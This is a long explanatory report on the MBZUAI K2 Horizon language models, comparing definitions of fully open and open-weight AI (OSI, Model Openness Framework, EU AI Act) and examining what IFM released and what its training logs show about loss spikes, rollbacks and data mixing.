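# K2 Horizon and the Difference Between Fully Open and Open-Weight AI Models

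## What can be released with a language model, and how "open" is defined

K2 Horizon is a family of six large language models from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. IFM released it on 3 September 2026. The models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and MBZUAI calls them the largest fully open models in history. The university uses "fully open" to mean a release that includes the training data, code and training records along with the finished model.

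Most models that people call open are open-weight. The developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run it, but keeps the material used to build it private. Access to that material matters mostly to people who want to check a developer's claims, repeat the work, or find out whether their own writing went into the model. People disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to count as "fully open", and nearly all of the disagreement is about data.

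Despite the similar names, K2 Horizon and MBZUAI's earlier K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, which come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### From raw text to finished model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the preceding tokens and its weights, also called parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Anyone who has the weights and a description of how they fit together (the architecture) can run the model.

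Pre-training sets most of the weights. The developer gathers text, much of it from the web, filters out junk and duplicates, converts the rest to tokens and feeds it through the model in batches. After each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity it pushes down is the loss, which for a text of *T* tokens is

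$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A loss of 2 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5% on geometric average. Large training runs last weeks or months and process trillions of tokens.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, list what a training run produces or uses besides the final weights. The paper launched an initiative of the same name by researchers at MBZUAI, the company Petuum and several American universities to release models with everything that went into them. The first item on the list is the training data. Outsiders can use it to look for questions from a benchmark (a standard test) that slipped into training and inflated the score. Anyone training the model further can also use it to avoid repeating documents, since repetition tends to make the model worse.

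Code and settings also matter for reproducing a model. Meta disclosed the mixture of sources behind its first LLaMA model, and other groups rebuilt that mixture as an open dataset called RedPajama. Models trained on the rebuilt data did not fully reproduce LLaMA's benchmark results, which suggests that some step in the processing or training was missing from the public account. Such steps can be small, and Liu and colleagues found it essential to keep 32-bit precision for one table of numbers used to encode each token's position in the text.

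During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. They are normally used to recover from hardware faults. Researchers can also use them to see when an ability appeared, or to start a new experiment partway through training instead of from scratch. Resuming from a checkpoint works best if it includes the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. Training logs record the loss, the size of each adjustment and the state of the machines at each step. GLM's developers studied such logs from their own language model to find a remedy for sudden jumps in the loss.

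Mid-training is a shorter stage after pre-training that uses more carefully chosen text. Developers use it to add mathematics, code, and long documents that train the model to handle long inputs. It produces the same kinds of material as pre-training, but with a different dataset. Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. It usually starts with examples of requests and good answers. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another model grades the attempts. The data for post-training therefore includes tasks and graders as well as text. Developers evaluate the model at the end, and often during training. These evaluations produce scores, and developers may also keep the test code and the model's raw answers.

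In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. In a mixture of experts (MoE), many of the parameters sit in parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing layer picks a few experts for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up, while the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, roughly determines how much computation each token requires. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, so two models with the same total parameter count can differ several-fold in the compute needed to train them.

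Synthetic data is text that a model or another program generates, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems or web pages rewritten as questions and answers. A model whose outputs are used to train another model is called a teacher model. Even if a developer publishes all of the teacher's output, the record of how the new model was trained may be incomplete, because the teacher's own training data may be secret.

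### What the definitions require of the data

LLM360 set a high standard for openness. Liu and colleagues described its models as coming with all the training code and settings, every intermediate checkpoint, the logs, and "full disclosure of the exact pre-training data used". In *Crystal* (2024), a paper on one of the early models, the LLM360 team promised that each future release would also include the datasets, preparation scripts, training code, numerous checkpoints and a complete analysis. They argued that making all the data available would make the models fully auditable.

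This standard is somewhat loose, though. Liu and colleagues compared fourteen earlier models on seven kinds of disclosure, and they counted pre-training data as available if there were scripts for reconstructing it. Such scripts are a data recipe, meaning a description or program for rebuilding a dataset that the developer does not release. Even so, only four of the fourteen models (GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and Pythia) had disclosed everything in the table, and all four had trained on 0.4 trillion tokens or fewer. The framework also covered only pre-training, which used nearly all the data in 2023. This is a limitation now that later training stages account for much of what a model can do.

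The best-known definition belongs to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. It published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The Definition starts from four freedoms that software users already have: to use the system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Exercising them takes access to the "preferred form to make modifications", which for ordinary software is the source code. For a machine-learning system the OSI settled on three elements:

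- the parameters, under terms that the OSI approves;
- the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence;
- "data information", detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

Data information describes the training data and is separate from the data itself. It must include a complete description of all data used in training, covering where the data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what the parameters might include, and it does not mention training logs.

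The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by what the law permits. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say exactly where to find public data that others can inspect, and data that others can buy or otherwise obtain. They must describe data they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The requirement to share open data is stricter than the Definition's own wording, which requires developers only to list the data and say where to find it. Volunteers who tested existing models against the Definition found that Pythia, Google's T5, Ai2's OLMo and two LLM360 models passed, and that Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The OSI does not treat these results as certification.

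### Is a description of the data enough?

Many people in the free-software world thought the OSI had conceded too much. *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kühn, 2024) makes this complaint. Bradley Kühn wrote it for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, in the week the Definition came out. A reader's comment on LWN, a news site about Linux, quotes a similar warning from Tom Callaway that a "loophole that makes data optional" would devalue the term "open source" everywhere else. The argument treats training data as the equivalent of a program's source code. A programmer who publishes a working program with only a good description of its source code has not published open-source software.

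The critics disagreed about what should have to be released. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for offices that manage open-source work inside organisations, compare their positions. The Free Software Foundation would call an application nonfree if its training data is unreleased, but accepts that using it could be ethically excusable if the data is, for example, personal medical records. Kühn was unsure whether training only on publicly available data is the only way to respect users' rights, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. The slides also record the opposite complaint, that the Definition is too strict. Thousands of people have built new versions of Meta's Llama without its training code, and none of the top commercial releases meet the Definition.

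The Open Source Initiative (OSI) rejects the analogy between training data and source code. A computer can rebuild the same program from source code that people wrote line by line, whereas a model picks up its behaviour during training, a process that even its developers struggle to repeat exactly. The OSI says practitioners mainly need the weights and the code to change a model, and the volunteers who analysed existing systems ranked training and data-processing code above access to the data. The OSI also argues that laws allowing a developer to train on a text often forbid sharing it, and that material in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. On this argument, a rule requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to models built from freely shareable text, while closed competitors could also train on text they can't share.

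This answer works well for modifying a model but less well for studying one, which is also among the four freedoms. The OSI grants that training data is important for study, though *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* describes the data as "a benefit, not a requirement". Without the text itself, an outsider with even a thorough description of the data cannot tell whether a particular test question or novel was in the training set, and those are among the main things people want to check. The legal argument explains why a developer may be unable to provide more than a description, but it doesn't remove this difficulty.

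### Grades instead of a single line

Another approach is to grade releases. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), which the Linux Foundation backs, sorts 17 components into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short summaries of the model and its data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Only Class I, "Open Science", includes the datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and log files, so a model can qualify as an "Open Model" without any released training data.

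Class I requires the developer to provide the data from every kind of training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The data may carry any licence or none, although the framework disqualifies a release if its weights or code come with usage restrictions. The developer should supply the text both before and after processing, but may instead link to curated raw datasets elsewhere if it also provides the preprocessing code. A data recipe is therefore enough for the top grade here too. Developers classify their own models, and White and colleagues rely on other people to dispute false claims.

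The European Open Source AI Index, run by academics at Radboud University in the Netherlands, scores models on 14 dimensions, from training datasets to licences and documentation. It scores the data behind the base model separately from the data behind the version people use, because developers often publish the fine-tuning data but not the pre-training data. According to *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), the index counts any one of four forms of data disclosure as satisfactory. A list of sources helps people who want to enforce their rights, the exact data mixture helps theorists, the filtering method helps anyone trying to replicate the model, and the full dataset helps other developers. Blankvoort acknowledges that an "open-data" model may therefore lack what a given user needs.

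So the same release can pass one test and fail another. A developer who publishes only a list of sources satisfies the European index on data but fails the OSI's data information requirement and Class I. Publishing filtering code and links to public web archives may well satisfy all three, even if the developer hosts no documents. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which decides what counts as a "digital public good", has the strictest test and requires that all the data used in a system be available. Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker reported that standard in *Europe and Open Source AI* (July 2026) and expected the definition of open-source AI to keep changing for some time. She advised the European Union to build anyway, using the OSI's Definition as the minimum for public funding and giving more money and computing time to projects that go further.

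### "Free and open-source" under the EU AI Act

European law also uses the phrase, but its test is much less demanding. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, and the rules also apply to providers outside the EU.

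A provider is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider from outside the EU is then also exempt from appointing a representative there. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model for free. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users.

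Weights released without training data do qualify, since the conditions do not mention data. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls this a minimalist definition that guarantees neither access to the data nor any practical chance of replicating the model. The European Open Source AI Index, run by academics, warns that if the word "open" brings lighter regulation, companies have a reason to stretch its meaning, a practice the index calls open-washing.

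The law still requires open-source providers to have the copyright policy and publish the summary of training data, because a free licence need not reveal much about that data. The summary follows a six-page template from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped text, the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, the provider must list the top 10% of domain names, which the template ranks by the amount of content taken from each. A newspaper might learn from this list that its website was a large source, but not which articles the developer used.

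*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search for every summary published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect, found only five. None came from the major providers, although several of them had released updated models since then.

The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). By the rule of thumb above, a model with 50 billion active parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Providers of models with systemic risk must supply all the documentation, however open the release. They must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure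 it against theft.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, did not change these terms. Its most consequential change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), was to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's online text *Article 53* labels every passage that the Omnibus added or altered, and the article has no such label. Enforcement did change that summer, when the AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and sanction on 2 August, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL points out. K2 Horizon came out a month later.

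### A checklist for comparing releases

Scoring each component of a release separately is more useful than giving the whole release a single label, which leaves out too much detail. Eight components cover most of what the definitions above require, and a developer can supply each in full, in part or not at all. An open-weight model may come with only its weights, a licence and some test scores.

The table has separate rows for pre-training and post-training data because a combined score can hide the complete absence of one of them. The *Openness Index Methodology*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, averages the two scores. The licence row covers only the weights and code because the terms on data are often separate and complicated. For example, the licence note in the European Open Source AI Index's *K2* (2026), an entry on an earlier MBZUAI model, reads "code and models under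 Apache 2, datasets complicated".

This report counts a data recipe as partial because a recipe that works at release may produce a different dataset two years later. Web pages disappear and hosts withdraw files, as the Open Source Initiative acknowledges in its remarks on public data. This standard is stricter than LLM360's table or Class I of the Model Openness Framework.

| Component | Full | Partial |
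|---|---|---|
| Weights | Base model and finished model, both downloadable | Only one of them |
| Licence | Anyone may use, change and share the weights and code, commercially too | Limits on purpose, field or number of users |
| Pre-training data | The complete processed text, downloadable | A recipe, links, a list of sources, or some of the text |
| Mid- and post-training data | The complete data for every later stage, including text from teacher models, tasks and graders | Some stages or datasets only, or a recipe |
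| Code | Data processing, training and evaluation | Some of these, or only code for running the model |
| Checkpoints | Copies from throughout training, at every stage | A handful, or one stage only |
| Logs | Step-by-step records as files or a public dashboard | Charts or summary figures |
| Evaluations | Scores with the code and settings needed to rerun the tests | Scores alone |

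## What K2 Horizon released in September and November 2026

MBZUAI set up the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in May 2025. IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its founder, Eric Xing, is also MBZUAI's president. Besides the K2 series, IFM develops Jais, an Arabic language model, and PAN, a model that simulates real-world environments. K2 Horizon belongs to the LLM360 family of models.

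In its announcement of 3 September, MBZUAI (2026) called K2 Horizon "the world's largest fully open AI models in history" in the headline and "the largest fully open model release in AI history" in the text. It said every model came with "weights, code, training data, and methodology". Hector Liu, who directs IFM's Silicon Valley lab, added that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way".

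The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National repeated the superlative in its headline, *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, but in the story Combs (2026) wrote that the university described K2 Horizon as "one of the largest". The weaker wording is easier to defend, since NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and NVIDIA has also published large training datasets.

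IFM's launch post, *Introducing K2 Horizon*, was more cautious about data than MBZUAI's announcement, which did not mention recipes as an alternative to releasing the data. The post promised "training data or detailed data-construction recipes", and said that where IFM could not redistribute data, it would disclose how it had built and mixed it. Cornelißen (2026) reported the same promise in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German-language site KIberblick. On the checklist above, releasing recipes instead of data earns a partial score rather than a full one.

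### The six models

Four of the models are dense and two are mixtures of experts. The 36B model also uses experts in its attention layers, the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens. The figures below come from the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report IFM published in November. The intended uses come from MBZUAI's announcement.

| Model | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Pre-training tokens | Size of final weights | Intended use |
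|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B-A23B | MoE | 379.2 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 758 GB | Large company servers |
| 36B-A4B | MoE | 37.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 75 GB | Local and on-premise servers |
| 32B | Dense | 34.8 billion | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 70 GB | Laptops and on-premise servers |
| 7B | Dense | 9.0 billion | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 18 GB | Phones |
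| 3.7B | Dense | 5.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 10 GB | Phones |
| 0.9B | Dense | 1.1 billion | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 2.2 GB | Watches and glasses |

The sizes in the models' names and the column of active parameters both leave out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Five of the models have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, which makes these tables large, so the "7B" model stores 9 billion parameters. The same five can handle up to 524,288 tokens at once, according to the configuration files that Cornelißen checked, and the smallest model can handle 131,072.

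Training the flagship took roughly 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations before post-training, by the usual rule of thumb for training compute. The dense 32B model took about 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, nearly twice as much, although it has less than a tenth of the parameters. Both estimates include about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training per model, and both are well below the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk.

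### What people could download at launch

IFM put weights for all six models on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models, on 3 September. It had not yet released much of the other material. IFM wrote in *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the model card (description page) for a compressed version of the flagship, that it had released the final checkpoint and that "intermediate checkpoints, along with the data and the training code, will be released".

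The 32B model was unfinished. IFM published it as "Stage1", gave results only for the first stage of its final training, and wrote "final checkpoint to be released" on its model card, *K2-Horizon-32B-FP8*. IFM had gone further with the 7B model, at least according to its *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, which states that intermediate checkpoints "are released".

Cornelißen noticed the disagreement between the cards and tried the links on 4 September. The 7B card described the training data, recipe and code as public. But the two datasets linked from the model cards, K2-Horizon-Pretrain-Data and K2-Horizon-Midtrain-Data, returned HTTP 401, an error meaning that access requires authorisation. Neither was among IFM's 17 public datasets. Hugging Face gives anonymous visitors the same error for a private page and for one that doesn't exist, so the test can't show whether IFM had uploaded either dataset.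 Cornelißen did not consider the launch a fraud, but said that IFM had announced the release before delivering everything in it. He advised anyone who wanted K2 Horizon for its reproducibility to check the state of the data before committing to the model.

Launch coverage mostly omitted this gap. The Express Tribune published a Reuters story under the headline *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), although the flagship model's card still listed the data and code as future releases.

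Some technical organisations used the more modest label "open-weight". Artificial Analysis called the flagship a "new open weights model" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The project behind vLLM, a popular program for running language models, calls K2 Horizon an "open-weight IFM model family" in *K2-Horizon-375B*. IFM itself tagged its 7B page "open-weights", and the tag appears above hanseungwook's *Document tool_call_format API options*, a proposed edit to that page. These labels don't contradict "fully open", since every fully open model is also open-weight, but "open-weight" was the more accurate description of the flagship in the first days of September.

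The datasets that IFM later released have different names from the two that Cornelißen tried, and IFM seems to have filled their pages at different times. An early copy of the *SFT-Reasoning* page has a description, a licence and a list of five collections, but Hugging Face's viewer found no data files there. An early copy of the page for *TxT360 v2*, the web-text collection, already shows rows of text.

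### The November inventory

The technical report opens with a list of released artifacts, each linked to a public page. The K2 Team counts 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes (TB) of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The release also includes 23 quantized builds, which are copies of the models that store each weight with fewer bits to fit on smaller machines.

The checkpoints come from every stage of training. Each of the five larger models has between 68 and 70, and the 0.9B model has 36. IFM saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but deleted most of them as training went on, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. The logs are on a public dashboard from Weights & Biases, a service for recording training runs. The code covers data preparation, all the stages of training, evaluation and running the finished models. Eight of the repositories deal only with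 mid- and post-training data.

The training data comes in five collections, all of them made for pre-training:

| Collection | Contents | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxT360-v2 | Web text, questions and answers | 5.29 TB | CC BY 4.0 |
| Math-Reasoning | Solutions to mathematics problems, rewrites and dialogues | 4.46 TB | Apache 2.0 |
| Code-Reasoning | Programming tasks and solutions | 3.28 TB | Apache 2.0 |
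| SFT-Reasoning | Instructions and worked answers, written out as plain text | 0.16 TB | Apache 2.0 |
| Pretrain-Behaviors | Generated texts that show planning, reasoning and similar behaviour | 8.37 TB | Apache 2.0 |

The K2 Team used the SFT-Reasoning collection in pre-training, despite its name. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers.

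Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, covers the models, the code and four of the datasets. It lets anyone use, change and share the material, including commercially, as long as they keep the legal notices. Cornelißen found it on all six model cards at launch. CC BY 4.0 gives similar freedom in return for credit. The November terms are clearer than those in September, when IFM said only that datasets would carry their "applicable licenses" and gave another attribution licence, ODC-BY, as the example. But IFM can license only the rights it holds, and the people who wrote the web pages in TxT360-v2 keep any copyright they have.

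The inventory has no upload dates, so for most of the checkpoints, data and code, the public record shows only that they were uploaded between the launch and the November report. That report also lists final weights for the 32B model, which were missing at launch.

The 3.7B and 7B models also changed. Some of their scores in the report come from later "anti-doom-loop" checkpoints, and the K2 Team describes an extra training stage meant to stop small models from repeating themselves endlessly. Anyone comparing results for these two models needs to know which checkpoint produced them.

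In its September announcement, MBZUAI said that a technique for producing several tokens at once made the models "roughly 3X" faster, but the K2 Team reports a speed-up of up to 2.2 times in the technical report. MBZUAI also promoted "dynamic model routing", which sends each task to the most cost-effective model in the family, but the technical report's list of released code includes no repository for it.

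### Data to download, to fetch and to regenerate

The 21.6 TB is far from all of the models' training data. Someone who wanted all of it would have to get it in three ways.

The five collections above are the simple case, because anyone with enough storage can download the text itself.

A second body of pre-training text has to come from other organisations because the K2 Team does not redistribute it. This text comes from public datasets of web pages, code, mathematics and instructions, many of them from NVIDIA. The parts the team selected came to about 9.4 trillion tokens. The team also withheld its multilingual text, about 1.9 trillion tokens. Both figures describe the text available for mixing, and the report does not equate them with the amount used in training.

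The K2 Team names the public datasets and the parts of each that it kept, so an outsider could download much of this material while it remains online. The multilingual text would be harder to reproduce. The Arabic portion, for example, includes a corpus that an earlier team assembled for Jais from web crawls, public datasets, books and news, and that description probably isn't enough to recover the same documents.

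The K2 Team describes the mid- and post-training data as 106 million documents and trajectories (records of a model working through a task step by step), containing 1.17 trillion tokens. The inventory lists no dataset for either stage, only a statement that the data "can be regenerated with the released pipelines". IFM's pipelines produced about 75% of the trajectories. The rest came from elsewhere, including public post-training datasets that outsiders could look for.

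The 543 billion tokens of long programming solutions that the K2 Team set aside for mid-training may be an exception. The team says it released the full Code-Reasoning collection they belong to. If the released files include them, people can download a substantial piece of the mid-training text under a pre-training heading.

Regenerating data is much less exact than downloading it. Rerunning every pipeline would produce text of the same kind, but not the text K2 Horizon was trained on. The pipelines use other developers' models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write tasks and attempt them, and some also search the web for source material. A language model usually gives a different answer each time it runs, and search results change.

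A working data pipeline may be good enough for a developer who wants to train a similar model. The K2 Team points out that open releases rarely disclose how their data was made. In one respect, a pipeline is more useful than a finished dataset, because a developer can alter it and produce more data. It is much less useful for an audit, which needs the original text.

The missing data matters even though mid-training accounts for only about 11% of the tokens in the flagship's pre-training and mid-training combined. The K2 Team aimed its mid- and post-training data at long documents and agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Agentic work is also one of the things MBZUAI advertised most heavily.

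The K2 Team also describes the released data inconsistently within the November report. In the abstract, it promises "pre-training data", which is close to what it delivered. In the introduction, it says it releases "the training data" for all six models, which is too broad. The September cards went even further and linked to a mid-training dataset, but the November inventory has no collection of that name.

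### K2 Horizon on the checklist

The table applies the checklist to the 375B flagship. The launch column is based on the flagship's model card and IFM's launch post, and the scores are based on the November inventory.

| Component | At launch | In November | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Finished model | Finished model and earlier versions, including base models | Full |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Full |
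| Pre-training data | Promised, as data or a recipe | Five collections to download; public and multilingual datasets not redistributed | Partial |
| Mid- and post-training data | Promised, as data or a recipe | Pipelines for regenerating it, but no dataset listed | Partial |
| Code | Training code promised | Data processing, training and evaluation | Full |
| Checkpoints | Promised | 68, from every stage | Full |
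| Logs | Promised | Eight runs on a public dashboard | Full |
| Evaluations | Scores and some settings | Scores and the Eval360 testing code | Full |

The two partial scores cover quite different amounts of disclosure. For pre-training, outsiders can download terabytes of the actual text and are told where to find much of the rest. For the later stages, they mainly have what they need to make a substitute.

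The full score for evaluations applies to the tests that IFM ran itself. IFM took rival models' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could and used its own software to get the rest, so rerunning Eval360 would not reproduce every number in its comparisons.

The K2 Team says the release follows the LLM360 definition of open source. The claim is fair by the standard of LLM360's 2023 comparison table, which accepted data recipes, but it is harder to reconcile with *Crystal*, which later promised to include the datasets.

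## What the training records show and what outsiders could repeat

The training logs and technical report for K2-Horizon-375B-A23B, the flagship, show that the K2 Team changed the training data partway through and that it abandoned a stretch of training and went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. They also show that the team chose its data based on a prediction that contradicted its own measurements. Someone with only the weights can count the model's parameters and test what it does, but can't learn any of this from them.

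### Building the flagship

The flagship has 61 layers. In all but the first three, a routing layer selects eight of 192 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The routed experts hold 97% of the model's parameters, so the model uses 23.6 billion parameters on any one token, about one-sixteenth of its total.

The K2 Team pre-trained K2 Horizon for 450,000 steps on 15.1 trillion tokens. Each step used a batch of about 33.6 million tokens, half the size the team had first planned. In tests on three much smaller models, halving the batch size lowered the final training loss by between 2.7% and 5.1%. The improvement on held-out text was only about 1% at best, and one of the three models got slightly worse.

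Pre-training had two phases because the team started before it had finished all its data pipelines. Phase 1 covered 7.05 trillion tokens. Phase 2 covered 8.05 trillion, with more web text and with some of the source code replaced by worked reasoning about code. The team started phase 2 from the phase 1 weights but discarded the optimizer state and brought the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, back up gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1, 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2, and 0.98 at the end of the run. These losses aren't directly comparable between phases because the text was different, and a reader who didn't know about the change in data would think the model had got worse.

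The team kept the learning rate constant to the end of pre-training, then averaged the weights of the last four checkpoints saved for averaging, which were 1,500 steps apart. Mid-training started from that average. It added about 1.9 trillion tokens in four stages, during which the maximum input length grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak.

Post-training began with five separate copies of the model. The team used reinforcement learning to turn each copy into an expert on one kind of work: web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions, which included practice at admitting ignorance. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, and a program or another model scores them. Training then compares each score with the rest of its group:

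$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of attempt *i*, and *G* is the number of attempts. A positive *A<sub>i</sub>* makes the choices in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Merging the five expert models into one took a few minutes and no further training. A plain average would have diluted whatever only one of them had learned, because a weight changed in only one model would keep just a fifth of that change. For most of the weights, the team therefore averaged each one only over the models in which it had changed. The attention layers and shared experts process every token, so their weights had changed in all five models, and there the team used a second method that allows for overlapping changes.

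The merged model kept most of what the experts had gained. On τ³-Banking, a test of tool use, the score was 11.0 before reinforcement learning, 24.0 for the tool-use expert and 19.5 after merging. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, the merged model scored 68.1, compared with 62.5 for the search expert. The team finished with 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning aimed at weaknesses it had found in the merged model.

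The reinforcement-learning records also show that one curve can easily mislead. The reward used to train the office-work expert rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but it included penalties for badly formed tool calls. The score for the work itself rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the apparent gain came from avoiding penalties.

### Loss spikes and the 40 rollbacks

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. To find spikes, the K2 Team compares the loss at each step, *y<sub>t</sub>*, with the median of the recent past, *m<sub>t</sub>*:

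$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

MAD<sub>t</sub> is the typical distance of recent losses from that median, where "recent" means the last 1% of the run. An episode starts when *z* exceeds 5 and ends once *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps. IFM used the same measure on its previous large model, described in *K2-V2* (2025).

Most spikes in the flagship's run were short. Half of those in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, and training usually continued without harm. To catch longer spikes, a monitoring program checked the loss every half hour and, if it had stayed high for ten steps in a row, restarted the run from a checkpoint saved shortly before the spike. Engineers could also manually restart from an earlier checkpoint. The team counts a restart as a rollback if it rewinds the run by more than 250 steps, the usual gap between checkpoints. There were 40 rollbacks,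 35 of them after a spike. The largest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training.

The worst stretch of training came late in phase 1, when the loss, normally around 0.9, jumped to roughly 18 near step 199,555. Training restarted from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at almost the same step. Over ten attempts, six got as far as step 199,538, and five of those spiked within a few steps. Engineers went back to step 196,000, and the new branch got past this point, but more spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed it to continue.

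Those forty-odd restarts aren't among the 40 rollbacks, because each rewound the run by only a few steps. The team deliberately set no limit on how often the monitor can retry the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would show an engineer which checkpoint needed attention. If the branch from step 196,000 read the same batches in the same order, the text alone can't explain the spike, because the model got past that point with slightly different weights.

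The records for the other models put the flagship's troubles in context:

| Run | Steps | Spike episodes in the final history | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
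| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

More than two thirds of the flagship's phase-1 episodes happened on branches that the team threw away, so they never entered the released model.

The K2 Team suspects that the spikes continued because the learning rate was constant. In K2-V2, whose learning rate fell throughout, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The 0.9B is the only K2 Horizon model that shows the same pattern, with 91% of its spikes in the first 40%, and the only one whose learning rate fell during pre-training. The explanation is plausible but untested. The 0.9B model is also the smallest and has a different vocabulary and far less training data, so a proper test would train one model under both schedules.

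The records give weaker support to the team's claim that "grouped" normalisation made training much more stable. Normalisation rescales the numbers passing between layers. With the standard method, a single number in a list of length *d* can grow as large as √*d*, and splitting the list into *k* groups lowers the maximum to √(*d*/*k*). The flagship, which didn't use groups, had the most rollbacks per step. But the 7B model had 43 rollbacks with four groups, while the 0.9B model had only three without any. The six runs differ in too many other ways to settle the question, and the team doesn't report training the same model with and without groups.

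Outsiders can check all of this against the public logs. Replaying the spike at step 199,500 would be much harder. The flagship's 68 published checkpoints cover more than 500,000 steps, so they are over 7,000 steps apart on average, and the November inventory doesn't list the optimizer state needed to resume training properly. For an earlier model, also named K2, LLM360 published checkpoints from two loss spikes, each with a matching normal checkpoint, so that others could study what had gone wrong. The inventory lists no such set for K2 Horizon.

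### Choosing the data mix by prediction

Before the main runs, the K2 Team compared three mixes of the same sources. The web-heavy mix took 36.8% of its tokens from web text and 4.1% from instructions with worked answers. The SFT-heavy mix, named after supervised fine-tuning, took 23.0% from web text and 13.1% from instructions with worked answers. Mathematical reasoning made up 23.9% of the math-heavy mix, nearly double its share of the web-heavy mix.

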